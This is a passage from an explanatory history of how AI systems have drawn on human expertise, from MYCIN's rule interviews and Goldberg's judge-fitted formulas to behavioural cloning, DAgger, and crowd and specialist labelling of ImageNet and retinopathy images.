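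Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus cited a study of US Air Force instructors who taught student pilots a fixed order for looking at the instruments and believed they used it themselves. Psychologists recorded the instructors' eye movements in a simulator and found that they did not follow it. The brothers also had a chess master, Julio Kaplan, add up numbers read out at about one a second while he played at five seconds a move. He still did better than his opponent, a slightly weaker master. He was therefore probably not choosing moves by conscious, step-by-step reasoning, though he may have relied on unconscious processes that a rule could describe.

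When the philosopher Patrick Suppes asked MYCIN's builders whether they were modelling how doctors think or how doctors ought to think, they said they were doing neither. They wanted a program that reached good decisions in terms doctors could follow. The 1979 test suggests that a rule-based program can do this in a narrow field, even if no specialist thinks in rules.

Feigenbaum and Dreyfus also disagreed about exceptions. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck described experts who keep telling the engineer that a rule fails in certain cases, until their knowledge threatens to become "ten thousand special cases". Feigenbaum thought these cases were the expertise, and that the engineer's job was to collect them. Dreyfus took the endless exceptions as a sign that the experts had never been following rules. Patient interviewing will eventually collect most of the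 exceptions if their number is limited, but not if each new situation can produce another. MYCIN and PUFF support Feigenbaum's view for subjects with a limited set of findings and conclusions, but they provide little evidence about open-ended work such as teaching or negotiation.

*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1983) argues that MYCIN's rules also left out the knowledge needed to justify them and to decide when to use them. One rule advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children but did not include the reason, which is that the drug discolours growing teeth. Another checked that the patient was an adult before asking about alcoholism. Its author chose this order because few children are alcoholics, but the program did not record that reason. MYCIN could give the right advice without such reasons, but students could not learn them from the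 rules, and an engineer who changed a rule could easily undo something whose purpose nobody had written down.

### What the engineers counted as knowledge

In 1986, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe began studying the engineers who built expert systems, and she spent several years in their American laboratories. In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), she reported that they treated knowledge as something inside one person's head that an interview could extract. They usually questioned a single expert face to face and seldom watched that person at work among colleagues. Anthropologists expect people's accounts of what they do to differ from what they do, but the engineers tended to treat an expert's account as the knowledge itself.

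They described their own work in a similar way. In *The Construction of Work in Artificial Intelligence* (1993), Forsythe found that they regarded building and programming systems as their real work and discounted the meetings, messages, teaching and fundraising that she saw fill much of their day. She argued that people who overlook the social side of their own jobs will probably leave it out of a doctor's job too. In Collins's terms, they were overlooking collective tacit knowledge.

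The Stanford group's records are partial evidence against her view. Feigenbaum knew that experts could not state everything they knew, and running new cases exposed errors that an interview had missed. The MYCIN team also spent considerable time trying to understand the specialists' broader view of diagnosis and treatment. They knew that expertise could vary by place. In the 1976 messages, Jan Aikins passed on a warning that East Coast specialists would probably reject Stanford's certainty factors. Yu answered that if they had data to support their disagreement, "we had better know about it".

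Test cases catch only the mistakes that show up in the program's answers, though. They could not show whether a busy doctor would type in the findings or who on a ward would act on the advice. In 1979 the evaluators listed acceptance by physicians as an open question. Forsythe's fieldwork is good evidence of what the engineers overlooked, but not of how much better their systems would have been if they had watched more and interviewed less.

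### Language models as knowledge engineers

Language models can now take over part of the knowledge engineer's job. *Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026) proposes a system for energy companies whose senior engineers are about to retire. Experts would give structured interviews of 60 to 90 minutes and think aloud while solving real or simulated problems. Software would transcribe the recordings, and a language model would pick out facts, rules of thumb, warning signs and good practice. After the expert approved these items, staff could question a chatbot that looks up the relevant ones and cites them in its answers. Experts would have to consent in writing and could later have their material deleted.

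Cervera has not tested the system, but plans to have experts rate the accuracy of a sample of its answers, with a target above 85%. This check would catch false statements but could easily miss omissions, because an expert who left a decision out of the interview may not notice that it is also missing from the summary. MYCIN's specialists had a better chance of noticing omissions because they watched the program fail on new cases.

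One manufacturing project has run an experiment using videos instead of interviews. In *Tacit Knowledge Extraction via Logic Augmented Generation and Active Inference*, Lamazzi, Gangemi and colleagues (2026) gave language models three repair videos, including one of a phone battery replacement, and asked for every operation, tool and part. For comparison, experts had marked more than 90 operations by hand. Models that received only the transcript found 57% to 81% of the tools and 50% to 81% of the parts. When the researchers then asked the models to infer what else the work must have required, every model ended up with more than 90% of both and added no wrong ones.

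In one video, the technician said only to put a bracket back. The model correctly inferred, as the footage showed, that this required tweezers. It could do so because small brackets usually require them, as almost any repairer could have explained. This is the easiest kind of relational tacit knowledge, and the result does not show that a model can recover what only one experienced technician knows, such as how hard to pry before a screen cracks. The researchers have not yet tested whether anyone can carry out a repair from the extracted instructions. They have begun to apply the method to machine assembly in factories, and they plan a version that would question experts while they work.

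## Learning from what experts do, 1960–2011

Interviews depend on experts putting some of their knowledge into words. In the 1960s, psychologists who studied clinical judgement found a way to learn from experts' work without asking them to explain it. They collected a clinician's past decisions and the information behind each one, then looked for a formula that would have produced the same decisions. Computer scientists later did much the same with plant diseases, driving and flying.

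### A formula fitted to a judge

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested whether a formula based on a clinician's judgements could be more accurate than the clinician. He used 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Hospitals had diagnosed about half of the patients as psychotic and the rest as neurotic. Many psychologists believed that the two groups differed in the overall pattern of their scores, and that simply adding up the scores would therefore work badly.

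For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum:

predicted rating = constant + *w*₁ × score₁ + *w*₂ × score₂ + … + *w*₁₁ × score₁₁

Goldberg chose each formula's weights to bring its predictions as close as possible to one psychologist's ratings, without using the hospital diagnoses. He then measured how well the ratings and the predictions each correlated with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The typical psychologist scored 0.28 and the typical formula 0.31. Both scores are low, but 25 of the 29 formulas did better than the psychologist they were based on. When Goldberg fitted the formulas on half the patients and compared them with the psychologists on the other half, 86% of the formulas still did better. When he fitted them on only a tenth of the patients, 72% did.

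An equation from earlier research on judgement shows how a copy can beat the original:

accuracy of the judge = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Here *R*ₛ measures how closely the judge follows his own formula, and *R*ₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses. *G* is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. *C* measures whether the judge departs from his formula in the right cases. The judge's formula used alone has no such departures, so its accuracy is *G* × *R*ₑ.

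For the typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68, *R*ₑ 0.46, *R*ₛ 0.77 and *C* 0.08. The formula's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31. The psychologist's departures from the formula reduced this to 0.31 × 0.77, or 0.24, but some of them were good exceptions, which added back about 0.05. The others were lapses caused by such things as boredom, tiredness and distraction. The formula removes both, so it is more accurate than the psychologist only if the lapses did more harm than the exceptions did good. In one group of 181 patients the exceptions outweighed the lapses, and the psychologists' accuracy averaged 0.20, compared with 0.13 for their formulas.

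Averaging several experts' ratings removes much of the inconsistency without a formula. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings scored 0.35, and a formula fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. But averaging requires every psychologist to rate every patient. Using a formula takes much less work, and Goldberg noted that once it exists, the expert is "free to perform other activities".

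A formula modelled on a judge also repeats the judge's consistent mistakes. A rule based on earlier research into real diagnoses, which added three of the MMPI scores and subtracted two others, gave 0.44, better than any of the psychologists or their formulas. Goldberg therefore recommended modelling the judge only where reliable outcomes are unavailable. His example was a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre, who seldom learns what happened to the people who called.

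These formulas may also have contained little of the psychologists' skill. Robyn Dawes reported in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979) that, on the same diagnostic task, random weights did about as well as the psychologists' weights, provided that each had the right sign, and equal weights did slightly better. The formula mainly needed an expert to choose the scores and say whether each one pointed towards psychosis or away from it, which most experts could probably have done in an interview.

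Karelaia and Hogarth (2008), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled about fifty years of such research, covering 249 judgement tasks. People's judgements were fairly accurate on average, and much more accurate than those of Goldberg's psychologists. Karelaia and Hogarth treated the advantage of replacing judges with their formulas as depending on the task, which fits the equation. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, objected that earlier reviews may have produced biased estimates because they had not properly corrected for measurement error and similar flaws in the studies. Goldberg's result shows that a formula can outperform the judge whose decisions it was built from, but not how often this happens in other kinds of work.

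### Soybean diseases, told and learned

In the mid-1970s Ryszard Michalski's group at the University of Illinois compared learning from examples with interviewing an expert as ways to produce rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist, explained how to recognise each disease, and the researchers wrote his explanations as rules. A program then produced a second set of rules from cases that pathologists had already diagnosed.

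Each case was a list of facts about a diseased plant and its surroundings, such as the month, the rainfall and the colour of any spots. The researchers chose facts that a grower could easily determine in the field. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) gives the expert's rule for powdery mildew. Three signs are crucial and together count for 80% of the score: the month is August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and mildew is growing on their upper surface. Low rainfall and a normal or higher temperature make up the other 20%. A plant with all three crucial signs and a normal temperature, but normal rainfall, scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The system suggested the disease with the highest score and any others that scored almost as high.

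The learning program had no explanations to work from. It looked for combinations of facts that fitted the cases of one disease but not those of the others. One combination it found for purple seed stain was normal leaves with abnormal seeds of normal size.

Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, describes an early test on 376 new cases. Jacobsen's rules were right in 83% of them, and the program's rules got only one wrong. Jacobsen then worked hard on his rules and raised them to 93%, after which he adopted the program's rules as his own reference material. Michalski and Richard Chilausky published the comparison in 1980 as *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples*. The 1983 report gives these results for 340 test cases:

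| | Expert's rules | Rules learned from cases |
|---|---|---|
| First suggestion correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among the suggestions | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of suggestions | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The rules from the expert, Jacobsen, nearly always included the right disease but often failed to rank it first. He had evidently passed on which signs go with which disease, but his rules were much weaker on how to weigh the signs when two diseases look alike.

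The comparison was not entirely even, because Michalski and colleagues ran each set of rules with the scoring method and minimum score that experiments showed suited it best. The learned rules also depended on experts, who had diagnosed the cases and helped to decide which facts to record. Michie knew of no one else who could choose those facts, and found that experts could do so easily even when they could not state whole rules.

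The data also had problems, which Marion Edwards, a British researcher, found when she re-examined the public copy in 1990 and 1991. Bloedorn (1992) passed on her notes in *Soybean data explanation*. In 144 cases, the record described a plant's stem as both normal and bent over, probably because someone had swapped the codes for yes and no. Edwards could not reproduce the published results for the expert's rules and concluded that her copy differed from the original data. In her own tests, correcting the contradictions barely changed how often those rules found the right disease, from 82.9% to 83.0%.

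One disagreement she found is harder to settle. For phyllosticta leaf spot, the expert's rule required normal or high rainfall, whereas the learned rule required normal or low rainfall. The public data matched the learned rule, but another file from Michalski matched the expert's. If someone had recorded the rainfall wrongly, the program would have learned the mistake, and the learned rule would have been scored as right and the expert's as wrong on test cases containing the same mistake.

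Even so, a few bad records can't explain a gap of 26 percentage points. Pathologists' diagnoses probably contained information that Jacobsen's explanation left out. The result comes from one crop and one expert's rules, and the test cases came from the same collection as the learning cases.

Michie concluded from tests at his laboratory in Edinburgh that the more complex a mental skill is, the less of it an expert can put into words. He pointed out that experts train apprentices mostly by working through well-chosen examples, and proposed teaching computers the same way. A program would turn an expert's examples into rules, and the expert would read the rules and supply new examples wherever the rules looked wrong. By the mid-1980s his laboratory was building expert systems only this way.

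Training examples can come from actual outcomes as well as from an expert's decisions. Helmut Braun, a student at Illinois, wanted a program to forecast the Dow Jones share index. He tried training it on several years of a professional forecaster's predictions and, separately, on what the index had actually done. Michie expected actual outcomes to give better results in general, for the same reason that Goldberg preferred real diagnoses where they existed.

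### Recording drivers and pilots

Programs that imitate drivers or pilots have to cope with the results of their own mistakes. A driver who steers slightly wrong sees a different view of the road a moment later, whereas a psychologist's mistake about one patient does not change the next patient's scores.

At Carnegie Mellon University, Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted van. A neural network is a model made of many simple connected units, and its parameters are the strengths of the connections. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes the first version, which learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the correct steering direction, rather than from a human driver. After half an hour of training, it drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Colleagues had needed many months to program a system of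 similar ability by hand.

A later version, described in Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, learned from a human driver. It took in a camera image of 30 by 32 points and output one of 30 steering directions. Someone drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for five minutes while the program adjusted the network's connections to match the driver's steering. The network could then drive at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road it had never seen. Without anyone specifying which features to use, it learned to detect the painted lines on a road with lanes and to rely on the edges and shape of a single-lane road.

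But recordings of good driving are incomplete as training examples, because a competent driver stays near the middle of the road and never shows how to get back from the edge. Pomerleau had already noticed this problem in 1989. The later version of his program made 14 extra copies of each image, shifted to look as if the van were up to 1.75 metres to the left or right, and calculated how the driver's steering should change for each one. The network therefore learned ordinary driving from a person but learned recovery from Pomerleau's geometric calculations.

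Another problem was that the network started to get worse at taking bends during long straight stretches. The program kept a store of 200 recent images to train on. As new images came in, it mostly discarded those the network already handled well. Recording an expert for longer would not have solved the problem, since drivers spend most of their time on easy stretches.

For *Learning to Fly* (1992), Claude Sammut, Scott Hurst, Dana Kedzier and Donald Michie recorded three people who each flew the same route 30 times in a flight simulator, from take-off to landing. Whenever a pilot moved a control, the simulator logged the action and the state of the aircraft, including its speed, height and heading. This gave about 90,000 records. A program then used these records to build a decision tree for each control. A decision tree is a series of questions, here about the aircraft's state, that leads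 to an action. One tree for take-off amounted to a rule to pull the stick back once the aircraft is moving, until the nose is high enough. Bain and Sammut (2001) summarise the study in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*.

Michie and his colleagues had named this method behavioural cloning. The clones took off, flew the route and landed, and flew more smoothly than the pilots. Michie had found this "clean-up effect" in earlier work. Pilots make unnecessary movements and then correct them, in no consistent pattern. The program removed decision tree branches that rested on too few examples, which eliminated most of these erratic movements. Goldberg's formulas had beaten the psychologists for much the same reason, and cloning carries the same risk. A correct response to a rare event also rests on few examples, so the program can easily remove it too.

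Pooling several experts had helped in Goldberg's study, but the flight researchers kept each pilot's records separate. To hold a steady height, one pilot might adjust the throttle while another kept moving the nose up and down. Either method works, but a mixture of the two might not.

The log also did not record what each pilot was reacting to. People take a second or more to respond to something sudden, and a good pilot often acts before anything has visibly changed. The researchers therefore paired each action with the state of the aircraft a short time earlier, but they had to guess how much earlier.

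The researchers supplied some of the skill. They divided the flight into seven stages, and their hand-written code set when the clone moved to the next one. The clone had rules for what to do in each state but no representation of the goal. According to Bain and Sammut, it could fail completely in a situation outside the range of its examples.

One remedy was to bring back a little interviewing. In the 1990s a researcher named Stirling asked experts to rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly each control affects each goal. A program used the ratings to work out plans for many situations, including some in which a control had failed, and then compressed the plans into decision trees. The method worked on the same flight simulator and on a simulated steel mill, and it let the controller respond to breakdowns in ways that no expert had demonstrated.

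Michie and Camacho (1994), in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, argued that clones make explicit a skill that its owners cannot explain. This is true in that a decision tree can be printed and read. But Bain and Sammut admit that the trees were often large and hard to understand, and they had to simplify their example of a turn heavily to make it readable, so a working clone did not necessarily provide an explanation that could be taught.

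### How small errors grow

A clone's brittleness can be analysed mathematically. Suppose a clone performs a task of *T* steps and, in situations like those the expert met, makes a mistake with probability ε at each step. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be ε × *T*.

In the worst case, the first mistake puts the clone in a situation that the expert never showed, and it gets every later step wrong too. The probability that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε, and that mistake leads to at most *T* wrong steps in total. Adding this up over all *T* steps gives

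expected mistakes ≤ *T* × ε × *T* = ε*T*²

For example, a clone that is wrong once in a thousand steps (ε = 0.001) would make an average of 0.1 mistakes on a 100-step task if mistakes did not compound. If they do compound, the limit is 0.001 × 100², or 10 mistakes. This is higher than the true worst case, which is about 5, because a mistake at step 60 can spoil only the steps that are left. But the worst case still grows with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length can roughly quadruple the mistakes.

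Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound of this kind in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. They traced the problem to an assumption behind ordinary machine learning, that a model will meet the same kinds of cases in use as in training. A clone breaks this assumption because its own actions affect what it meets next. Testing it on recordings held back from training does not reveal the problem, because the expert was in control in those too, so a clone can match the expert's choice 99.9% of the time on such a test and still crash.

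Not every clone does so badly. If a van drifts ten centimetres off line, its camera still shows a familiar road, and the next steering command will probably bring it back. The danger is greatest where a small error quickly leads to an unfamiliar situation. Unlike General Electric's recorded machine tools, a clone responds to its sensors, but it has learned good responses only for situations close to its examples. Developers who train robots on recordings of people still face this problem.

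### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to let the learner act during training and to bring the expert back. With Geoffrey Gordon, they published a simple and influential version in 2011, called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and a program trains a first model on the recording.
2. The model performs the task, at first sometimes sharing control with the expert, while the program records every situation that comes up.
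3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action he or she would have taken.
4. The program adds the new labels to all the earlier data, trains a new model on everything, and goes back to step 2.

If the model drifts towards the edge of the road, the expert's labels now show how to steer back. Pomerleau had to calculate such corrections and guess which ones the network would need. DAgger removes this guesswork because the model's own mistakes determine which situations the expert labels. If the model can learn to match the expert on the combined data, the expected number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to *T* instead of *T*².

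DAgger's inventors tested it on a car-racing video game, with a human player as the expert. When a model was trained only on the player's laps, the car kept falling off the track, and more laps did not help because they were all much alike. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, the car stopped falling off.

Experts have to do more for DAgger than for a recording. Instead of just flying, a pilot has to return repeatedly to judge situations created by the model's mistakes, some of which may be new to the pilot too. Labelling also separates the decision from the feel of the controls. A driver normally turns the wheel a little, sees what happens and adjusts, but when labelling has to give the right amount of steering for a car that isn't responding. For somatic skills, in Collins's sense, these labels may be less reliable than what the expert does when actually driving. Outside a video game,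 somebody also has to let an unfinished model drive badly enough to reach the situations that need labels.

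## Labels from crowds and specialists, 2005–2020

DAgger relied on an expert to label whatever situations the learner got into. Image-recognition programs needed millions of labels, more than any one expert could supply. In 2005 Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can pay strangers small amounts to do small tasks, and within a few years researchers were using it to label photographs. Labelling medical scans took more knowledge, so medical researchers recruited doctors.

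Crowd and specialist labelling projects go through much the same steps. Organisers choose the categories, write guidelines and train the annotators who attach the labels. They then collect several labels for each item, measure how often the annotators agree, settle disagreements and release a single label for each item. Every step loses some of the annotators' judgement.

ImageNet, first published in 2009, is the best-known collection labelled by a crowd. Its most widely used part has 1,000 categories, with about 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images for measuring a model's performance. A well-studied example of labelling by specialists concerns diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the back of the eye. In 2016 Varun Gulshan and others at Google trained a neural network to detect it from about 128,000 photographs. Eye doctors from a panel of 54 had graded each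 photograph three to seven times.

### Categories and guidelines

ImageNet's makers took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns with their synonyms and arranges them from general to specific. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), they chose the challenge's 1,000 categories so that none would contain another. They consulted no wildlife experts, although 269 of the categories are wild animals. For *Bugs in the Data* (2022), Luccioni and Rolnick had 20 specialists check those 269. The specialists found 11.5% of them unclear and 11.9% overlapping with others. For example, ImageNet has separate categories for meerkats and mongooses, although a meerkat is a kind of mongoose.

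Even well-defined categories limit what an annotator can express. The usual scale for diabetic retinopathy has five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative, the stage at which abnormal new blood vessels grow. The disease gets worse gradually, but a doctor who thinks a moderate case is about to become severe can only grade it moderate. The labels used to train hiring software can lose even more. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* gives the example of a model that learns from people labelled "good candidate" or "not a good candidate". A recruiter who thinks someone would suit one team but not another cannot record that with either label.

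ImageNet's annotators got only a definition and a link to Wikipedia as guidance. They looked at a grid of photographs and ticked every one that contained the object. The makers had found the photographs by searching for the category's name, so each already had a proposed label. The annotators only checked that label, which is a much smaller task than naming what is in a picture. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, point out that the annotators never chose between categories and did not know what the other categories were. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and someone who is shown a small dog and asked "Is this a Scotch terrier?" may well say yes, and may say yes again when asked about a different breed.

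Even specialists can apply the same detailed guidelines differently. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade photographs using the standard written scale, and the specialists drew the lines between grades in different places. They could not tell from the definitions, for example, whether an eye with many small bleeds near the centre of the retina was moderate or severe. For a related condition, some counted fatty deposits up to twice as far from the centre of vision as the protocol allowed.

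The three specialists settled these questions by discussing particular photographs, and agreed on more exact definitions as they went. Ryle's point about rules applies, since the written scale did not specify how to apply it. Afterwards all three said they had graded more precisely than doctors usually do in practice. Their labels were therefore more consistent than ordinary clinical judgement, but also somewhat different from it.

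### What more votes can and cannot fix

Annotators get tired and make mistakes, so most projects collect several labels for each item. For ImageNet, at least ten people voted on a sample of images in each category, and the creators used those votes to estimate how much agreement the category needed. An image might need five votes to be accepted as a Burmese cat but fewer to be accepted as a cat. The label of an accepted image did not show whether the vote had been close.

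ImageNet's makers later checked 1,500 of the test images and found five errors, so 99.7% of the labels were correct. But Luccioni and Rolnick's specialists judged 12.3% of the labels to be wrong on 13,450 validation images in the wild animal categories, ranging from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles. The worst category was the black-footed ferret, an endangered, nocturnal animal. At least 48 of its 50 images were mislabelled, and almost all of those showed pet ferrets indoors.

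Voting removes mistakes that annotators make separately, but not those they share. If ten annotators do not know that there are two kinds of ferret, they will all approve a photo of a pet ferret labelled as the other kind. The dataset makers' own check probably had the same weakness, because people easily accept a plausible label when nobody has suggested a better one.

Crowds do better at noticing ordinary things. *Microsoft COCO* (2014) describes a collection of everyday scenes in which crowd workers marked objects from 91 categories. The combined answers of several workers included more of the objects present than any single expert's did. Finer distinctions, such as those between similar species, require knowledge that every worker in a crowd may lack. Research cited by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* found that one expert's label was better for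 such distinctions than the average of ten crowd labels.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. This can be misleading, because two people who guess will also agree on some items. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreements and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

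Suppose two readers look at 100 scans and agree on 80 of them. Each reader calls 30 scans positive and 70 negative. If they labelled at random at these rates, both would say "positive" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the scans and "negative" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. The readers' agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect. Of the 40 scans that at least one of them called positive, they agreed on 20.

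If each reader calls only 10 scans positive and they still agree on 80, none of those agreements is on a positive scan. Chance agreement is then 0.82, and kappa falls to about −0.11.

Krause and colleagues cite earlier studies in which kappa between graders of diabetic retinopathy ranged from 0.40 to 0.65. They used weighted kappa, which counts a two-grade disagreement as four times as serious as a one-grade disagreement, and each of their three retina specialists scored between 0.82 and 0.91 against the group's final answer. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because weighting usually raises kappa when most disagreements are small.

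Kappa cannot show why two people disagree. One of them may have been careless, the guideline may be vague, or the scan itself may be ambiguous, and each cause needs a different remedy. A high kappa also does not show that the labels are right, as the ferret example shows.

### Weighting the annotators

A majority vote gives a careful annotator no more influence than a careless one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each annotator is without needing to know the right answers. It works as follows:

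1. Treat the majority's answer to each item as provisionally true.
2. For each annotator, estimate how often he or she gives each possible label when the true answer is, say, "mild" or "severe".
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of every possible answer to each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For example, suppose that positive and negative scans are equally common, and that the method has estimated that Anna is right 90% of the time and Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time. Anna calls a scan positive, while Ben and Carl call it negative. The probability of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the scan is positive and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is negative. The probability that the scan is positive is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, even though the majority called it negative.

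The method can also use labels from a grader who makes consistent errors. If a grader usually labels moderate eyes "severe", the method detects this in step 2 and treats that grader's "severe" as evidence for "moderate".

The method depends on each item having exactly one true answer, because the error rates in step 2 measure departures from that answer. If two of ten doctors trained in a different tradition and, for good reasons, grade borderline eyes more strictly, the method will treat their view as error and adjust for it. In its standard form, it also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If ten people all mistake pet ferrets for wild ones, it will rate them as very reliable because they keep agreeing.

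### Settling disputes by discussion

Krause and colleagues tested whether discussion produces better labels than voting. Three retina specialists first graded 1,958 photographs separately. They then reviewed every photograph they disagreed on until they reached a consensus, a process called adjudication.

The researchers treated the consensus as the correct grade. By that standard, the individual specialists had found between 74.4% and 82.1% of the eyes with moderate or worse disease. A majority vote of the three found 88.1%, so about one case in eight was identified only through discussion. When discussion changed the majority's grade, it more often raised it than lowered it.

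Three other ophthalmologists, eye doctors without the specialists' further training in retinal disease, graded the same photographs. Their majority vote differed from the specialists' consensus on 193. A retina specialist reviewed these cases and attributed 36% to missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another 20% involved artefacts, such as specks of dust on the lens, which can look like microaneurysms. A further 16% were disagreements over whether a red spot was a microaneurysm or a bleed, which can determine whether the disease is graded as mild or moderate.

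With better labels, the researchers could also see an improvement in their model that errors in the majority vote had hidden. When they gave the model sharper images, its score for detecting mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 measured against the consensus, but hardly changed measured against the majority vote. On this scale, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Adjudication is slow, but the team needed it for only 3,737 of the images used in development, and the other 1.6 million had ordinary grades.

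The study cannot show how often discussion made a grade worse. If a confident colleague talked a specialist out of a correct grade, the consensus grade would be wrong and the specialist's first answer would count as the error. The released grade also leaves out the reasoning behind it, including which features persuaded the others, and how hard the case was.

### One answer or several

When a project releases a single label for each image, a model can be marked wrong for a correct answer. Tsipras and colleagues found that more than a fifth of 10,000 ImageNet validation images contained objects from at least two categories. In nearly a third of those, most annotators thought the main object was not the one named by the official label. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) also argues that in such cases the label is only one of several equally valid descriptions, and that the choice reflects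 the labelling process more than the image.

Models can learn the quirks of the labelling process. In ImageNet's pictures of the pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet, people often wear military uniform, which is a separate category. Most annotators consider the uniform the main object, but models still predict "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues suggest that models have learned which label ImageNet tends to use for such scenes. This raises a model's ImageNet score but does not help the model recognise objects elsewhere.

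Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued from 2013 onwards that projects should keep annotators' disagreements instead of settling them by majority vote. In their view, disagreement carries information about how clear an item is and how well the categories fit it. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, developed this argument for language, where people may disagree because a question is subjective or has several plausible answers. She objected to treating all such variation as noise and listed public datasets that keep every annotator's label. *Position* (2026) goes further and argues that every reference label is a human construction.

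A model can learn directly from a split vote. If two of three graders call an eye moderate and one calls it severe, the training program can use the error

−(⅔ × ln *p*(moderate) + ⅓ × ln *p*(severe))

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each grade. The error is smallest when the model gives "moderate" two-thirds and "severe" one-third. With a single label, the program would push the model towards complete confidence in "moderate". Developers can also record who gave each label. Krause and colleagues did so in a limited way, by training their model to predict the grades from two different groups of graders as separate outputs.

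The retinopathy study is also the best evidence here for giving each image a single label. More than half of the 193 disagreements came from missed signs or artefacts, and a closer look could correct them. A model trained on the split votes would learn to treat dust as a possible sign of disease. A clinic also needs a single answer, because it has to decide whether or not to send the patient to a specialist.

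How to handle a disagreement should therefore depend on its cause. Discussion is worth paying for when annotators may have missed something they would all recognise once it was pointed out. When they have seen the same things and still differ, for example over whether a remark is rude, a single answer records only which view prevailed. Borderline eyes are an intermediate case, because the specialists reached agreement partly by tightening the definition. Projects that need one answer can still keep the original labels, which they have already paid for.

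### Relabelling ImageNet in 2026

Volkov and colleagues at the Czech Technical University in Prague have relabelled all 50,000 of ImageNet's validation images, and their project shows how much the method has changed. They trained seven annotators in-house instead of using an anonymous crowd, and assigned them groups of related categories, where possible on subjects they already knew. The annotators studied each category's images and wrote a working definition before labelling anything. Software suggested objects and labels, which the annotators could accept, change or ignore.

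The team had expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, but new questions kept coming up, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun or a face in a mirror counts as a face. At first, annotators had to mark every object they could find, including those only a few dozen pixels across, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The team narrowed the rule to objects that stand out at first sight and revised other definitions midway. Annotators are now reviewing earlier images using the final guidelines and suggestions from newer models.

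Researchers who relabelled ImageNet images found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, that a third of the images needed more than one label, and that 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 72.5% on the old labels and 77.6% on the new ones. EVA-02, the most accurate of the models trained on ImageNet's own labels, scored about 91% on both. Part of GPT-5.4's gain comes from more lenient scoring, since any of an image's valid labels now counts as correct. But the difference between the two models' gains fits the view that a model trained on ImageNet learns the dataset's labelling habits as well as its objects.

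Language models have become useful but unreliable annotators. Volkov and colleagues had annotators reconsider their labels on a set of difficult images wherever GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had disagreed with them. The annotators accepted or incorporated the model's answer about half the time. The team concludes that people and models together do better than either alone, but warns that suggestions may bias annotators towards a model's answer.

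Specialist knowledge is still scarce. None of the seven annotators was a wildlife expert, so they had to look up similar species online. One snake was labelled "Saharan horned viper". The team traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah to correct the label to "sidewinder", a nearly identical American species.

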